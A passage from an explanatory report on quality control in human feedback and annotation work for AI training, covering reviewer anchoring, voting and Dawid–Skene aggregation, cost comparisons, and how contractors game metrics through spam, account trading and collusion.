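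Some of this gain may not be learning. The dropout rate was 47% without feedback, 61% with expert feedback and 78% with self-assessment, and if the weaker writers left, the averages would rise without anyone improving. The expert who wrote the comments also scored the results, though without knowing which group a review came from. Hundreds of other workers scored the same reviews against the same checklist and found no significant difference between the groups. The writers may therefore have partly learned what one expert liked, but the other workers' scores were erratic, so this is weak evidence.

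Reviewing other people's work might teach the reviewer. Zhu and colleagues found in 2014 that reviewing trained workers better than doing more tasks did, but they used subjective tasks such as brainstorming. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested this on difficult web searches with right answers. Untrained workers answered 48% of the questions correctly. Workers who first solved two extra questions got 54% right, those who checked two other workers' solutions got 55%, and those who read two expert solutions got 61%. Checking a peer's work therefore helped hardly more than extra practice did. In a second experiment, workers who checked a short solution and then a long one did about as well as those who read expert solutions. Longer solutions seemed to teach more, whether or not they reached the right answer.

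Another group in the first experiment answered two questions and then saw the correct answers with an expert's solution. These workers became less likely to make one common mistake, stopping at an intermediate step, but their overall accuracy was only 51%. On a question where that mistake was not a risk, they scored 26%, compared with 43% for people with no training. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that the workers looked only at what they had got wrong and skipped the rest of the solution. A writer who receives a rejection with a rule attached may likewise learn the rule without learning to judge answers.

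Talking to a colleague has a more limited effect. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), workers who discussed a task with a partner did that task better. When they later worked alone, they improved only if an expert had also given feedback, and the researchers attribute the improvement to the expert. None of these experiments tested what happens when the feedback is wrong. But if people learn from an expert's corrections, they will probably learn an expert's mistakes the same way.

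### Writing, testing and changing a rule

A client can find many bad rules by running a pilot before the project starts. Several writers separately answer the same items using the draft guidelines, while a few experts answer them without reading the guidelines. If the writers disagree, the wording may be ambiguous. If they agree with one another but not with the experts, the rule itself may be wrong.

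A pilot can't test a rule that none of its items involve. If a mistaken rule affects 2% of items, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 150 items to raise the chance to 95%. Writing items to test each rule takes less work. Someone other than the rule's author should write two or three items for which following the rule might produce a bad result. One question about warfarin would have exposed the problem with the rule about professionals.

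Once work begins, the vendor should log every dispute, with the item, the rule the reviewer relied on, the person who settled the matter and the reason. Miceli and colleagues recommend that clients and vendors document who resolved discrepancies and whose reasoning lay behind the categories. Sorting the log by rule is as important as keeping it. In the first week of the example, reviewers send back about 60 correct ratings because of one line in the guidelines. These rejections are spread across 60 people, roughly one each, so they look like ordinary carelessness when the log is sorted by writer. Sorting by rule groups them under that line, which shows that something is wrong with it.

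The remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining, giving feedback to or removing annotators who don't follow instructions, and rewording ambiguous instructions. If an item doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, the team should reprocess or drop it. If the wrong kind of annotator did the work, as when a project needs human preferences but gets an AI model's, the team should filter out those annotators.

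Writers also need a way to appeal past the reviewer to someone who can change the rule or put the question to the client, because a reviewer enforcing the guidelines correctly can only repeat them. A rejection should not count against the writer while an appeal is open, since a writer who fears for their standing will comply instead of appealing. *Taking A HIT* (2016), a study of rejected work on Mechanical Turk, argues that reducing risk and increasing trust should be a primary aim in designing such platforms. Vendors could also count successful appeals towards promotion, so that some reviewers have noticed a bad rule before.

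Every version of the guidelines needs a date, and every item needs a record of the version that applied. Suppose the client corrects the rule after 13 weeks, when the project has produced 13,000 ratings, 2,600 of them under that rule. The log of disputes won't identify most of the wrong ratings, because writers who complied had nothing to dispute. With dated versions, the vendor can limit the search to those 13 weeks, look for answers that mention a doctor, pharmacist or lawyer, and have people rate those pairs again without seeing the old verdict. It should also recalculate approval rates, since the writers with 82% approval were the ones who got these items right. Reviewers promoted under the old rule should be retrained.

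Some disputes should stay unresolved. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions for subjective questions too, which makes sense if the client has a preference. For example, a client who wants short answers is entitled to them and should write that down as a rule. Without such a preference, clearer instructions just favor one side of the dispute. Three of the interviewees believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they needed a single label for each in the next stage of their work.

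A reward model doesn't always need a single verdict. If three of five writers prefer the short answer and two prefer the long one, the client can keep all five votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points for the short answer. If a reviewer picks the winner and the vendor delivers only that verdict, training will push the lead wider than the writers' opinions justify. Votes don't help with questions of fact, though. If the writers split three to two over whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the client needs to ask a pharmacist.

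## Choosing between successive review and independent answers

A client can keep five votes on an item only if five people answer it without seeing one another's work. The usual pipeline, in which one person writes and another reviews, costs less and also works for long documents, which can't be put to a vote. Reviewers tend to leave plausible errors in place, while voting removes one person's mistakes but keeps those that most people share.

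### Four arrangements

In successive review, the reviewer sees the writer's rating of the warfarin item before judging it. The client pays for one full answer and a shorter review, and receives a single verdict that doesn't show how close the decision was.

With independent answers, three writers each judge the item without seeing the others' answers, and software counts their choices. If two pick B, the verdict is B. The client pays for three full answers, but also learns when a writer disagreed.

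A committee discusses the item and agrees on a verdict. A pharmacist on the committee can explain the interaction to two colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted them. Committees are expensive because they take several people's time, so clients usually save them for disputes, which someone has to notice first.

The last arrangement, Find-Fix-Verify, is for written work. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) introduced it for a word processor that sent text to workers on Mechanical Turk. One group marks passages that need work, a second rewrites only those passages, and a third votes on the rewrites. If the item were a written answer about warfarin, the person who spotted the dangerous sentence would not have to know how to rewrite it, and nobody would judge their own rewrite.

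### Combining independent answers

If each writer is right with probability p and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent writers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five writers this rises to 94.2%. Taking a majority lowers accuracy when most writers lack the necessary knowledge. If only 30% of writers would answer the warfarin item correctly, one writer picked at random has a 30% chance of being right, compared with 21.6% for a majority of three and 16.3% for a majority of five.

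A majority vote also gives every worker equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's errors when nobody knows the true answers. They designed the method for patient records, but it suits any set of labels from several people. For each possible true answer, it estimates how often each worker gives each label. This is more informative than a single accuracy score, because one worker may miss dangerous answers while another raises false alarms.

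Suppose three people check 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 300 are dangerous. Ana flags 95% of the dangerous answers, and Ben and Carl flag 60% each. All three wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Ana flags a particular answer and the other two pass it, so the majority verdict is "safe". To weigh the two possibilities, multiply how common each kind of answer is by the chance of getting these three verdicts:

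dangerous: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0456

safe: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316

The first figure is 59% of the total, so the answer is probably dangerous and Ana should win.

That calculation used error rates that a vendor wouldn't have. The method, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", estimates them by alternating two steps. One step estimates the probable true answers from the workers' error rates, and the other estimates the error rates from the probable true answers, as described in the documentation for Toloka's implementation, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*. The method commonly starts by treating the majority verdicts as true. By that standard, Ben and Carl seem to catch 72% of dangerous answers, and Ana seems to flag 10% of safe ones, because dangerous answers that only she flagged are treated as safe. With these rates, the disputed answer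 has a 21% chance of being dangerous. The next round counts it as 21% dangerous when estimating everyone's rates again, and the chance rises to 30%, then 35%, and eventually settles at 59%.

In this example, majority vote misclassifies about 60 of the 1,000 answers, including 55 dangerous ones that it passes. Dawid–Skene misclassifies about 46 and passes only 10 dangerous ones.

The method assumes that workers err independently once the true answer is fixed, so it doesn't correct for errors they share. If 95% of workers follow a mistaken rule, it will rate them as accurate and the other 5% as inaccurate. It also needs enough items from each worker to distinguish consistent errors from chance ones. Adding some items with known answers helps with both problems, as long as whoever wrote those answers didn't rely on the same mistaken rule.

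### One reviewer, then a committee

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, tracked labels through successive tiers. The 187 annotators graded damage to buildings in aerial images taken after hurricanes and other disasters. They produced 74,128 labels: 20,041 from drone images, 20,695 from crewed aircraft and 33,392 from satellites. All but eight were school students, who received a seven-minute lesson and then about 45 minutes of feedback from the organizers.

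The software cut the images into tiles, and one annotator labelled all the buildings in each tile. One reviewer then approved, edited or rejected the tile, and a rejected tile went to a different annotator. Finally, a committee inspected the reassembled, labelled images and corrected what it considered wrong.

| | Crewed aircraft | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Initial labels the committee revised | 25.27% | 36.95% |
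| Labels it revised after individual review | 14.05% | 20.86% |
| Reviewers' changes it upheld | 83.0% | 77.2% |
| Reviewers' changes it reversed | 8.7% | 10.4% |
| Labels reviewers left alone that it revised | 13.5% | 20.3% |

In the remaining cases where a reviewer had changed a label, the committee chose a third label. For drone images, the committee revised 6.85% of labels after review, but the team had not kept the initial labels, so nobody can tell how much the reviewers improved them.

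If we take the committee's verdicts as correct, we can use these figures to estimate what share of wrong labels the reviewers caught and what share of correct labels they spoiled. For aircraft images, review cut the share of labels that differed from the committee's by 11.22 percentage points. Of the changes, 83.0% fixed a wrong label and 8.7% spoiled a correct one, so reviewers must have changed about 15% of labels. The same calculation gives 24% for satellite images. In both sets, reviewers caught about half the wrong labels. They spoiled about 2% of the correct aircraft labels and 4% of the correct satellite labels.

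The reviewers were usually right when they changed a label, but they changed too few. They had left alone about 82% of the labels for aircraft and 74% of those for satellite that the committee revised after review. A client who sent a committee only the labels a reviewer had changed would miss most of the remaining errors. Two independent answers are a better way to find disagreements, because an annotator who sees the building differently has to record a different label.

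The committee's labels are not ground truth, since nobody inspected the buildings in person. The committee also saw the earlier labels, so it may have missed some errors for the same reasons the reviewers did. If so, the reviewers actually caught fewer than half of the errors. On the other hand, the committee saw whole buildings, while annotators and reviewers had often seen only parts, so some of its revisions may reflect the better view. When annotators gave parts of one building different labels, the software kept the most severe. The committee should therefore have had exaggerated damage levels to lower, yet most of its revisions raised them.

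Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the three image sources covered different disasters and had different groups of annotators, so the higher satellite figures can't be attributed to blurrier images alone. They recommend concentrating review on the images that attract the most revisions, which makes sense whatever the cause.

### Voting and successive checking compared

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman compared the two methods directly in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024). They asked 24 students to find small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert and trace their outlines. Half the students were in teams of three whose members worked independently, and each team's answer included whatever at least two members had marked. In the other teams, one student marked the panels, a second corrected the result and a third corrected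 it again. The researchers checked the results of both methods against a map that four experts had unanimously approved.

Voting produced fewer false detections. In the independent teams, the share of marked objects that were panels was 3 percentage points higher, and the share of marked area that was panel was 12 points higher. But these teams missed just as many panels. There were only four teams of each kind, the results only just reached statistical significance, and a score combining false detections with misses showed no significant difference.

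The voting rule helps explain why independent answers didn't reduce misses. If each person has a 30% chance of spotting an obscure panel, at least two of three will spot it only 21.6% of the time. Accepting any object that even one person marked would raise this to 65.7%, but would also leave more false alarms for someone to remove. The students were also cautious, and reported high confidence in 84% of the objects they marked. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues suggest asking annotators to mark doubtful objects too and having others re-examine them.

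In the same study, giving the most experienced member of an independent team two votes made no significant difference to detection and made the outlines less accurate. The six experienced students, who averaged 22 months of professional annotation work, had done no better than the others when working alone. Extra weight should therefore go to people with low measured error rates, as in the Dawid–Skene method, rather than to those with the most experience. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, a trial protocol, cites a similar finding that people extracting data from medical articles made errors in roughly 30% of cases, whatever their experience.

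Data entry is a cleaner test because every item has a definite answer on paper. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to different ways of finding them. Typing the data in again and comparing the two versions was substantially more accurate than checking the first version by eye, but slower. When the students who retyped the data made mistakes, it was because they had made the two versions match each other but not the original. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person settle mismatches.

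Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from medical studies and found errors in 0.29% of fields entered once and 0.14% of fields entered twice. The studies differed in many other ways, so the second entry may not explain the whole difference. The error rate was 6.57% when people had to find and interpret information in medical records, a task closer to rating a chatbot's answer.

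### Why reviewers leave errors alone

The most likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The clearest demonstration in paid online work comes from *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010), which asked workers to decipher passages so blurred that some words were unreadable on their own. Some workers started from a blank form, while others saw the previous worker's guesses. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house". In the group that saw earlier guesses, someone misread this as an invitation to ask for things, and later workers filled in words that fit the misreading. After sixteen workers, only 30% of the words were right. Several of the workers who started from a blank form read the passage almost perfectly.

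Other evidence on anchoring comes from people who correct a machine's suggestions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts labelled clinical text using software whose suggestions included deliberate errors. The median expert accepted about 20% of the wrong labels, though one accepted 8% and another 58%. Ten experts accepted a label meaning mental perseverance for a patient with a persistent cough. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this error, since no clinician would have chosen that label unprompted.

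People who edit a suggestion may still be influenced by it. The annotators in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), who divided videos into labelled segments, accepted 24.2% of the suggested segments unchanged, adjusted or relabelled the rest, and deleted none. Similarly, a reviewer may polish a paragraph of a written answer that should have been deleted.

Annotators don't always anchor on the labels they are shown. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), they made many corrections and accepted about 70% of suggestions in both rounds, so they didn't grow more compliant. However, the suggestions were of high quality, and the mistakes were fairly easy to see.

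Another reason to leave an error alone is that correcting it takes more work than approving it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people, who checked figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables in the companies' reports and believed that an AI had suggested the figures. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to correct it. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

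Given this result, following the earlier advice to make reviewers give a reason for each change will probably lower the damage rate but may also lower the catch rate. The advice suits projects where most items arrive correct. In other projects, a vendor could also ask for a short reason for each approval, such as the source the reviewer checked, so that approving an item and changing it take similar effort.

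Beck and colleagues cite 2022 work by Rastogi and others in which anchoring increased when people had less time to decide. In their own experiment, after adjusting for other differences between people, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

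Errors may also be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. If 5% of items are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 95% of the time. Experiments give mixed support for the idea that rare errors make reviewers less careful. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues gave students one photograph with many panels in a small area and another with the same number spread over an area 27 times as large. The students made more false detections in the sparse photograph but did not miss significantly more panels. Beck and colleagues started some participants with three wrong figures and others with three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how they handled the next seven. Three correct figures may be too few to make anyone less careful. The document-checking study that Cymek reviewed supports the idea better, since second checkers missed more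 errors after a highly reliable colleague had gone first.

Even attentive reviewers miss some errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* corrected 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they could recognize only if they understood the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and 79% of participants rejected it. Paying the most accurate 10% more made no meaningful difference, so lack of motivation was not the main problem.

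An approval is therefore weak evidence that an item is correct. When OpenAI re-examined answers that its trainers had called flawless, it found hundreds of errors.

### Separating the finding from the fixing

Find-Fix-Verify addresses the problem of reviewers who do too little. Bernstein and colleagues found that a lazy worker asked to both find and fix errors will choose the easiest one and stop. Given an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men*, one worker inserted only a single character. Others did too much. One replaced a word with ten synonyms in the same sentence, and another changed the book's title to *Of Mice*. The researchers estimated that about 30% of raw work on open-ended tasks was poor.

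To shorten a paragraph, up to ten workers independently marked passages they thought could be cut, and the software selected any passage that at least 20% of them had marked. Three to five other workers then rewrote each selected passage. They could read the whole paragraph but edit only the marked part, which limited the harm an overeager worker could do. Three to five new workers then voted on the rewrites.

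The 20% threshold makes this arrangement much better than a majority vote at catching errors that most people miss. If each of ten workers has a 30% chance of spotting an error, there is an 85% chance that at least two of them will mark it. Many of the marks will be false alarms, but the later stages can discard those.

The later stages still make many mistakes. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these, but they also removed 15 of the 89 good suggestions, a damage rate of about 17%. Of the 92 suggestions that remained, 18 were bad. That damage rate would be disastrous for an ordinary reviewer, but discarding a good suggestion does little harm here if another good one remains or the original text can be kept.

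In a separate test on proofreading, workers found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29. Each of the four they found but didn't fix was in the same passage as a more obvious error, which they fixed instead. They also failed where they lacked knowledge. One writer meant "GUIs" (graphical user interfaces), and the workers didn't know the abbreviation. But fresh eyes helped even on the researchers' own paper, where the system caught a grammatical error that eight authors, six reviewers and Microsoft Word had missed.

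Splitting the work makes the result less coherent, so a long answer needs someone to read it through at the end. Two workers who shortened different parts of one sentence couldn't see each other's cuts, and the results didn't fit together.

### Building on someone else's work

Seeing earlier work can help writers. Little and colleagues had workers describe 30 photographs, either with six people writing separately and others voting for the best description, or with six people in turn trying to improve the best description so far. Other workers rated the final descriptions 7.9 out of 10 when people had built on earlier versions and 7.4 when they had worked separately. The descriptions built on earlier versions were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, and this was enough to explain their higher ratings. Writers added facts that earlier ones had left out. That is useful in a description,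 but the same process could just as easily produce padding in a chatbot's answer.

After each attempted improvement, five people compared the new version with the old one, and only the winner went on to the next writer. In an ordinary pipeline, a reviewer's edit replaces what the writer wrote without any such comparison. Adding one would let a vendor catch some of the edits that make the text worse.

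When the workers invented company names, those who saw earlier suggestions produced slightly better names on average (rated 6.4 versus 6.2). But for four of the six companies, the best name came from people working separately. Workers who saw earlier suggestions borrowed from them. After someone used "chat" in all five names for an online chat company, the next two workers did too.

On the blurry text, 65% of words were correct when workers saw earlier guesses and 62% when they didn't. With a perfect way to pick the best guess for each word, independent work would have led by 76% to 71%. Neither difference was significant. Independent work produces a wider range of answers, but its value depends on having some way to recognize the good ones.

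### Matching the arrangement to the item

The cost of each arrangement depends mainly on how long an answer takes to produce and how long it takes to check. Suppose that writers get 20% of two-way ratings wrong, and that a rating costs $2.50 and a review $1.50. Reviewers catch half the wrong ratings and spoil 2% of the right ones, much as they did with the aircraft images. A specialist charges $9 to settle a disagreement and is right 95% of the time. If all items are equally hard, the results are:

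| | Cost per item | Items still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | $2.50 | 20.0% |
| Writer and one reviewer | $4.00 | 11.6% |
| Writer and two reviewers | $5.50 | 7.6% |
| Two writers, and a third if they disagree | $5.80 | 10.4% |
| Three writers, majority vote | $7.50 | 10.4% |
| Two writers, and a specialist if they disagree | $7.88 | 5.6% |

Review looks like better value than a simple vote, because a reviewer seldom makes a correct rating wrong, while a new writer gets 20% wrong. But this depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they caught 30%, close to the rate for rule-based errors in *Bias in the Loop*, 12.6% of ratings would still be wrong after two reviews. Voting works less well when items vary in difficulty. If writers got 5% of easy items and 35% of hard ones wrong, with equal numbers of each, a majority of three would leave 14.5% wrong. Paying for three answers to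 every item is unnecessary, because asking a third writer only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts and costs less.

For labels with a right answer, such as whether a reply contains a dangerous error, it is usually best to have two people answer independently and a specialist resolve disagreements. Many labels take only seconds to produce, so reviewing one costs about as much as getting a second answer. Independent answers can also be used to estimate each worker's errors. A client who can't afford a second answer for every item could buy second answers for a random sample and use the results to decide which kinds of item need more.

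Comparisons should get independent answers too, but for matters of taste the client should keep all the votes. The last column of the table does not apply to a preference between a short answer and a long one. Three votes at $2.50 cost $7.50 an item. If the disagreement is about a fact, as with warfarin, the item should go to a specialist even when the vote was lopsided.

Voting doesn't work well for long written answers, because no two will be the same. Suppose everyone is paid $50 an hour and a specialist takes an hour to write an answer. Having a reviewer edit it for 20 minutes brings the cost to about $67. Collecting three separate answers and having three people spend 15 minutes each choosing the best would cost about $188. A small version of Find-Fix-Verify would cost about $92: three people spend ten minutes each looking for problems, one spends ten minutes fixing them, and two spend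 five minutes each checking the fixes. For most answers, one reviewer is the sensible choice, preferably with a quick comparison of the versions before and after editing. When a mistake could hurt someone, Find-Fix-Verify is worth the extra $25. In those cases, if even one finder doubts a fact, the passage should go to someone who can look it up, because the only pharmacist among the finders may be the only person who notices a mistake.

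This kind of work originally cost much less. Bernstein and colleagues paid an average of $1.41 to shorten a paragraph with Find-Fix-Verify, of which $0.55 was for finding passages, $0.48 for rewriting them and $0.38 for checking. Proofreading cost $3.40 because they had chosen paragraphs full of errors. Little and colleagues paid $0.37 per image description, including $0.25 for the voters, for both successive review and independent answers.

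The worst fault in a rubric is often a missing criterion, which a reviewer can easily overlook when the existing ones all look reasonable. Several experts should therefore list criteria separately before meeting to discuss them. The client should bring every suggestion to that meeting, including those that only one expert made, and the committee can then merge duplicates, debate weights and reject bad ideas. If three experts at $100 an hour each spend half an hour alone and 20 minutes together, the rubric costs $250. That is a lot for one item, but it is only 2.5 cents per answer if the rubric is used to grade 10,000 answers.

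## How contractors and reviewers game the checks

A client relies on its writers and reviewers to try to get each item right, however it arranges them. A vendor can't see how hard someone is trying, so it scores what it can count, such as speed, the share of a writer's items that reviewers approve, and how often a reviewer agrees with the auditor. "We have metrics for everything," a team leader at one outsourcing firm said in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of data work. Good work usually raises these scores, but writers and reviewers can also raise them with much less effort.

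### What each score rewards

Suppose a writer earns $2.50 for each approved rating and needs six minutes to do one properly. Careful writers get 20% of ratings wrong, and reviewers reject half of the wrong ratings and 2% of the right ones. Reviewers approve 88% of a careful writer's ratings, so that writer earns about $22 an hour. A writer who clicks at random and spends one minute on each rating is right half the time. Reviewers approve 74% of those ratings, so that writer earns about $111 an hour.

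Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives people a reason to work slowly, so vendors add time limits. Outlier monitors its contractors with an on-screen timer, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. The pay rate drops when the allotted time runs out, and on some projects a worker who exceeds the permitted overtime earns nothing, so a tight limit penalizes careful work. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* describes documents, first shown to Bloomberg, that gave raters as little as three minutes to check an answer. Raters had to check subjects such as medication doses, and three minutes is barely enough to look up one drug interaction.

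Workers can keep high approval rates while doing worthless work. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, several of the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers labelled posts at random or by a fixed rule, without reading them. The usual entry requirement, an approval rate of at least 98%, doesn't screen out such workers, because many employers are afraid to reject bad work in case workers retaliate on review sites. The researchers checked how often each worker agreed with the majority and removed those below 25%. This catches random labels, but most of the posts took neither side on Brexit, so a worker who marked every post "neither" would have passed easily.

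Consistency checks have a similar weakness. All three platforms in *The Data-Production Dispositif* begin assessment by having workers redo the same data after some time. A worker who habitually chooses the longer answer will give the same result both times, so the check won't catch the habit.

A writer who knows the reviewer can also aim to please that person instead of following the guidelines. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two Indian annotation centres, describes projects staffed by entry-level annotators and senior colleagues who checked quality. On such a team, people probably soon learn what each checker tends to reject. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) and concluded that the priorities of people above the annotators dictate their work. If a reviewer likes brevity, a writer may start choosing a two-sentence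 warning about warfarin over a ten-sentence one. The writer's approval rate then goes up, and the reviewer's taste enters the data as if it were the writer's.

Reviewers can also approve items without reading them. If only 5% of items arrive wrong, a diligent reviewer who corrects half the errors but introduces errors into 2% of the correct items leaves 95.6% of items correct, compared with 95% for a reviewer who reads nothing. Ordinary audit samples are too small to detect that difference.

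Paying reviewers for the errors they find gives them a reason to report errors that aren't there. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a video captioning project in which reviewers earn $15 for a set of captions if the writer got every task at least 90% right, and up to $35 if the writer's accuracy was 30% or lower. The writer loses a bonus when a reviewer fixes mistakes. The extra money presumably compensates reviewers for making more repairs, but it also rewards needless rejections. Managers try to prevent these with random spot-checks. A reviewer must redo any batch with major problems and is suspended after three such batches.

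Collusion is less attractive when pay is set up so that the reviewer gains when the writer loses. Paying both for a clean set would make it more attractive.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed public account of gaming at a large vendor is Sam Blum's June 2025 article in the business magazine Inc. about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that trained Google's AI systems. Blum drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarizes the article as describing "spammy behavior" by unqualified contractors working on Google's Gemini models. Landymore relays more of the detail in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

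Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in the relevant fields, but one former contractor told Inc. that the company "just hired everybody who could breathe". Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with spam, which in the documents meant "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said many of the spammers still got paid because Scale couldn't catch them all.

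A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that clients often required particular degrees but nobody verified them. The manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, and that these contributors spammed every task. Even conscientious reviewers would struggle to keep up with that volume. If 800 people each submitted ten items a day and each review took five minutes, reviewing everything would take about 83 eight-hour shifts a day.

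Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. Some contributors whom Scale had caught came back by disguising their location, so the country bans did little to stop determined cheats, and they also shut out honest people in those countries.

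A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards that detected and removed spam before customers received anything.

Scale's reply and the contractors' accounts could both be true, since a vendor can pay for a lot of spam and still remove it before delivery. Finding out how much spam reached Google would require comparing what contributors submitted with what Google received, and no such comparison is public. Landymore wonders whether leftover spam might explain some of the errors in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence.

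It is also unclear how much of the spam was gaming. The figure of 800 is one former manager's recollection, and the definition of spam included incorrect information as well as gibberish. Unqualified people doing their best would have produced plenty of incorrect information. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on the website of the sociologist Antonio Casilli, accuses Scale of deliberately giving people unsuitable tasks to justify low pay. It also cites an investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while people on minimal wages did the work. If this is right, Scale's hiring caused some of the bad work its reviewers had to deal with.

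In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, and that the files included lists marking some contractors as "cheating". Business Insider's reporters reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Anyone with the link could open the files and edit some of them. The lists are evidence that Scale suspected these contractors, but they don't prove that the contractors cheated, and they could publicly embarrass an innocent person.

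### Accounts for sale

When a vendor bars people from one country, or pays them much less than people elsewhere, accounts registered in other countries become valuable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the trade in such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp, where sellers offer access to Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and other platforms. One reporter, posing as a buyer, agreed to pay $70 for an Outlier account. The seller then asked for another $30, took it, and demanded $50 more. The reporter stopped there and never received an account.

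Workers can also share an account instead of buying one. The reporters also posed as an account owner offering workers 40% of the earnings, and six people in Kenya discussed the work with them. One said a Canadian owner was already giving him 50%. On an account that pays $35 an hour, a worker with a 40% share would earn $14 an hour, and the owner would collect the other $21 without doing any of the work.

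Nobody knows how much of the work is done through false accounts. One man said he prepared ten a day, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his, but both were looking for business. Outlier wouldn't say whether it could be certain who was doing its tasks, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An American student who works for the company in Germany said it had begun banning far more people.

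Account trading undermines checks that depend on knowing who did the work. The exam results, degree and approval rate attached to a rented account belong to someone other than the person doing the work. Account trading also undermines majority votes, which rely on independent answers. If one person holds two of the three accounts in a vote and gives the same answer on both, that answer always wins, so the vote is no more accurate than that person alone. The client sees at least two matching answers on every item and may take the agreement as a sign of quality.

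Someone who rents an account may still do the work well. One of the Kenyan workers said vendors suspend accounts for poor work, which gives renters good reason to be careful.

### Collusion between writers and reviewers

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) defines colluding workers as those who share information to gain an advantage. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), another survey, notes that collusion resembles one person using many accounts, because in both cases several accounts behave alike. A writer and a reviewer who collude are harder to spot, since a dishonest approval looks the same as an honest one. In the example above, an honest reviewer would approve 20 of a careful writer's ratings in a row about 8% of the time. Across hundreds of pairs, many innocent ones will have such runs.

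Scientific peer review provides some evidence on how well collusion can be detected. At some conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, so a group of friends can bid for one another's. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) added simulated rings to two realistic sets of bids and tested whether software could find them. When ten reviewers had all bid on each other's papers, the best method did poorly. On average, only 31% of the people who were either in the ring or on the software's list of suspects were in both. In the two datasets, 54% and 35% of colluders escaped detection and had a fellow colluder review at least one of their papers.

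Vendors should find this easier because they can see verdicts as well as bids, and they can assign items at random. If a project has 50 reviewers and one of them is the writer's friend, random assignment sends that friend about 2% of the writer's items. If reviewers choose items from a queue, the friend could take all of them.

The 2018 survey considered network analysis of workers' relationships less useful for online marketplaces, where workers don't communicate. But vendors now put contractors in large chat channels. In 2024, one general channel for Remotasks, another Scale platform, had 461,000 members. These channels help people understand the guidelines, but they also let writers meet reviewers.

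Contractors who both write and review may collude without any agreement, because each has a reason to go easy on colleagues who may soon be reviewing them. How common any of this is in human feedback work is unknown.

### Random ratings and sabotage

People mostly game the checks to earn money with less effort, but the contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one was sometimes trying to sabotage the models' training. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

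It is reasonable to doubt that one person acting alone makes much difference. Suppose careful raters choose B over A 88% of the time, which gives B a two-point lead under the Bradley–Terry formula. If one rater in a hundred always chooses A, the lead shrinks to about 1.9 points. It falls to 1.3 if one in ten always chooses A, and to 1.7 if one in ten chooses at random.

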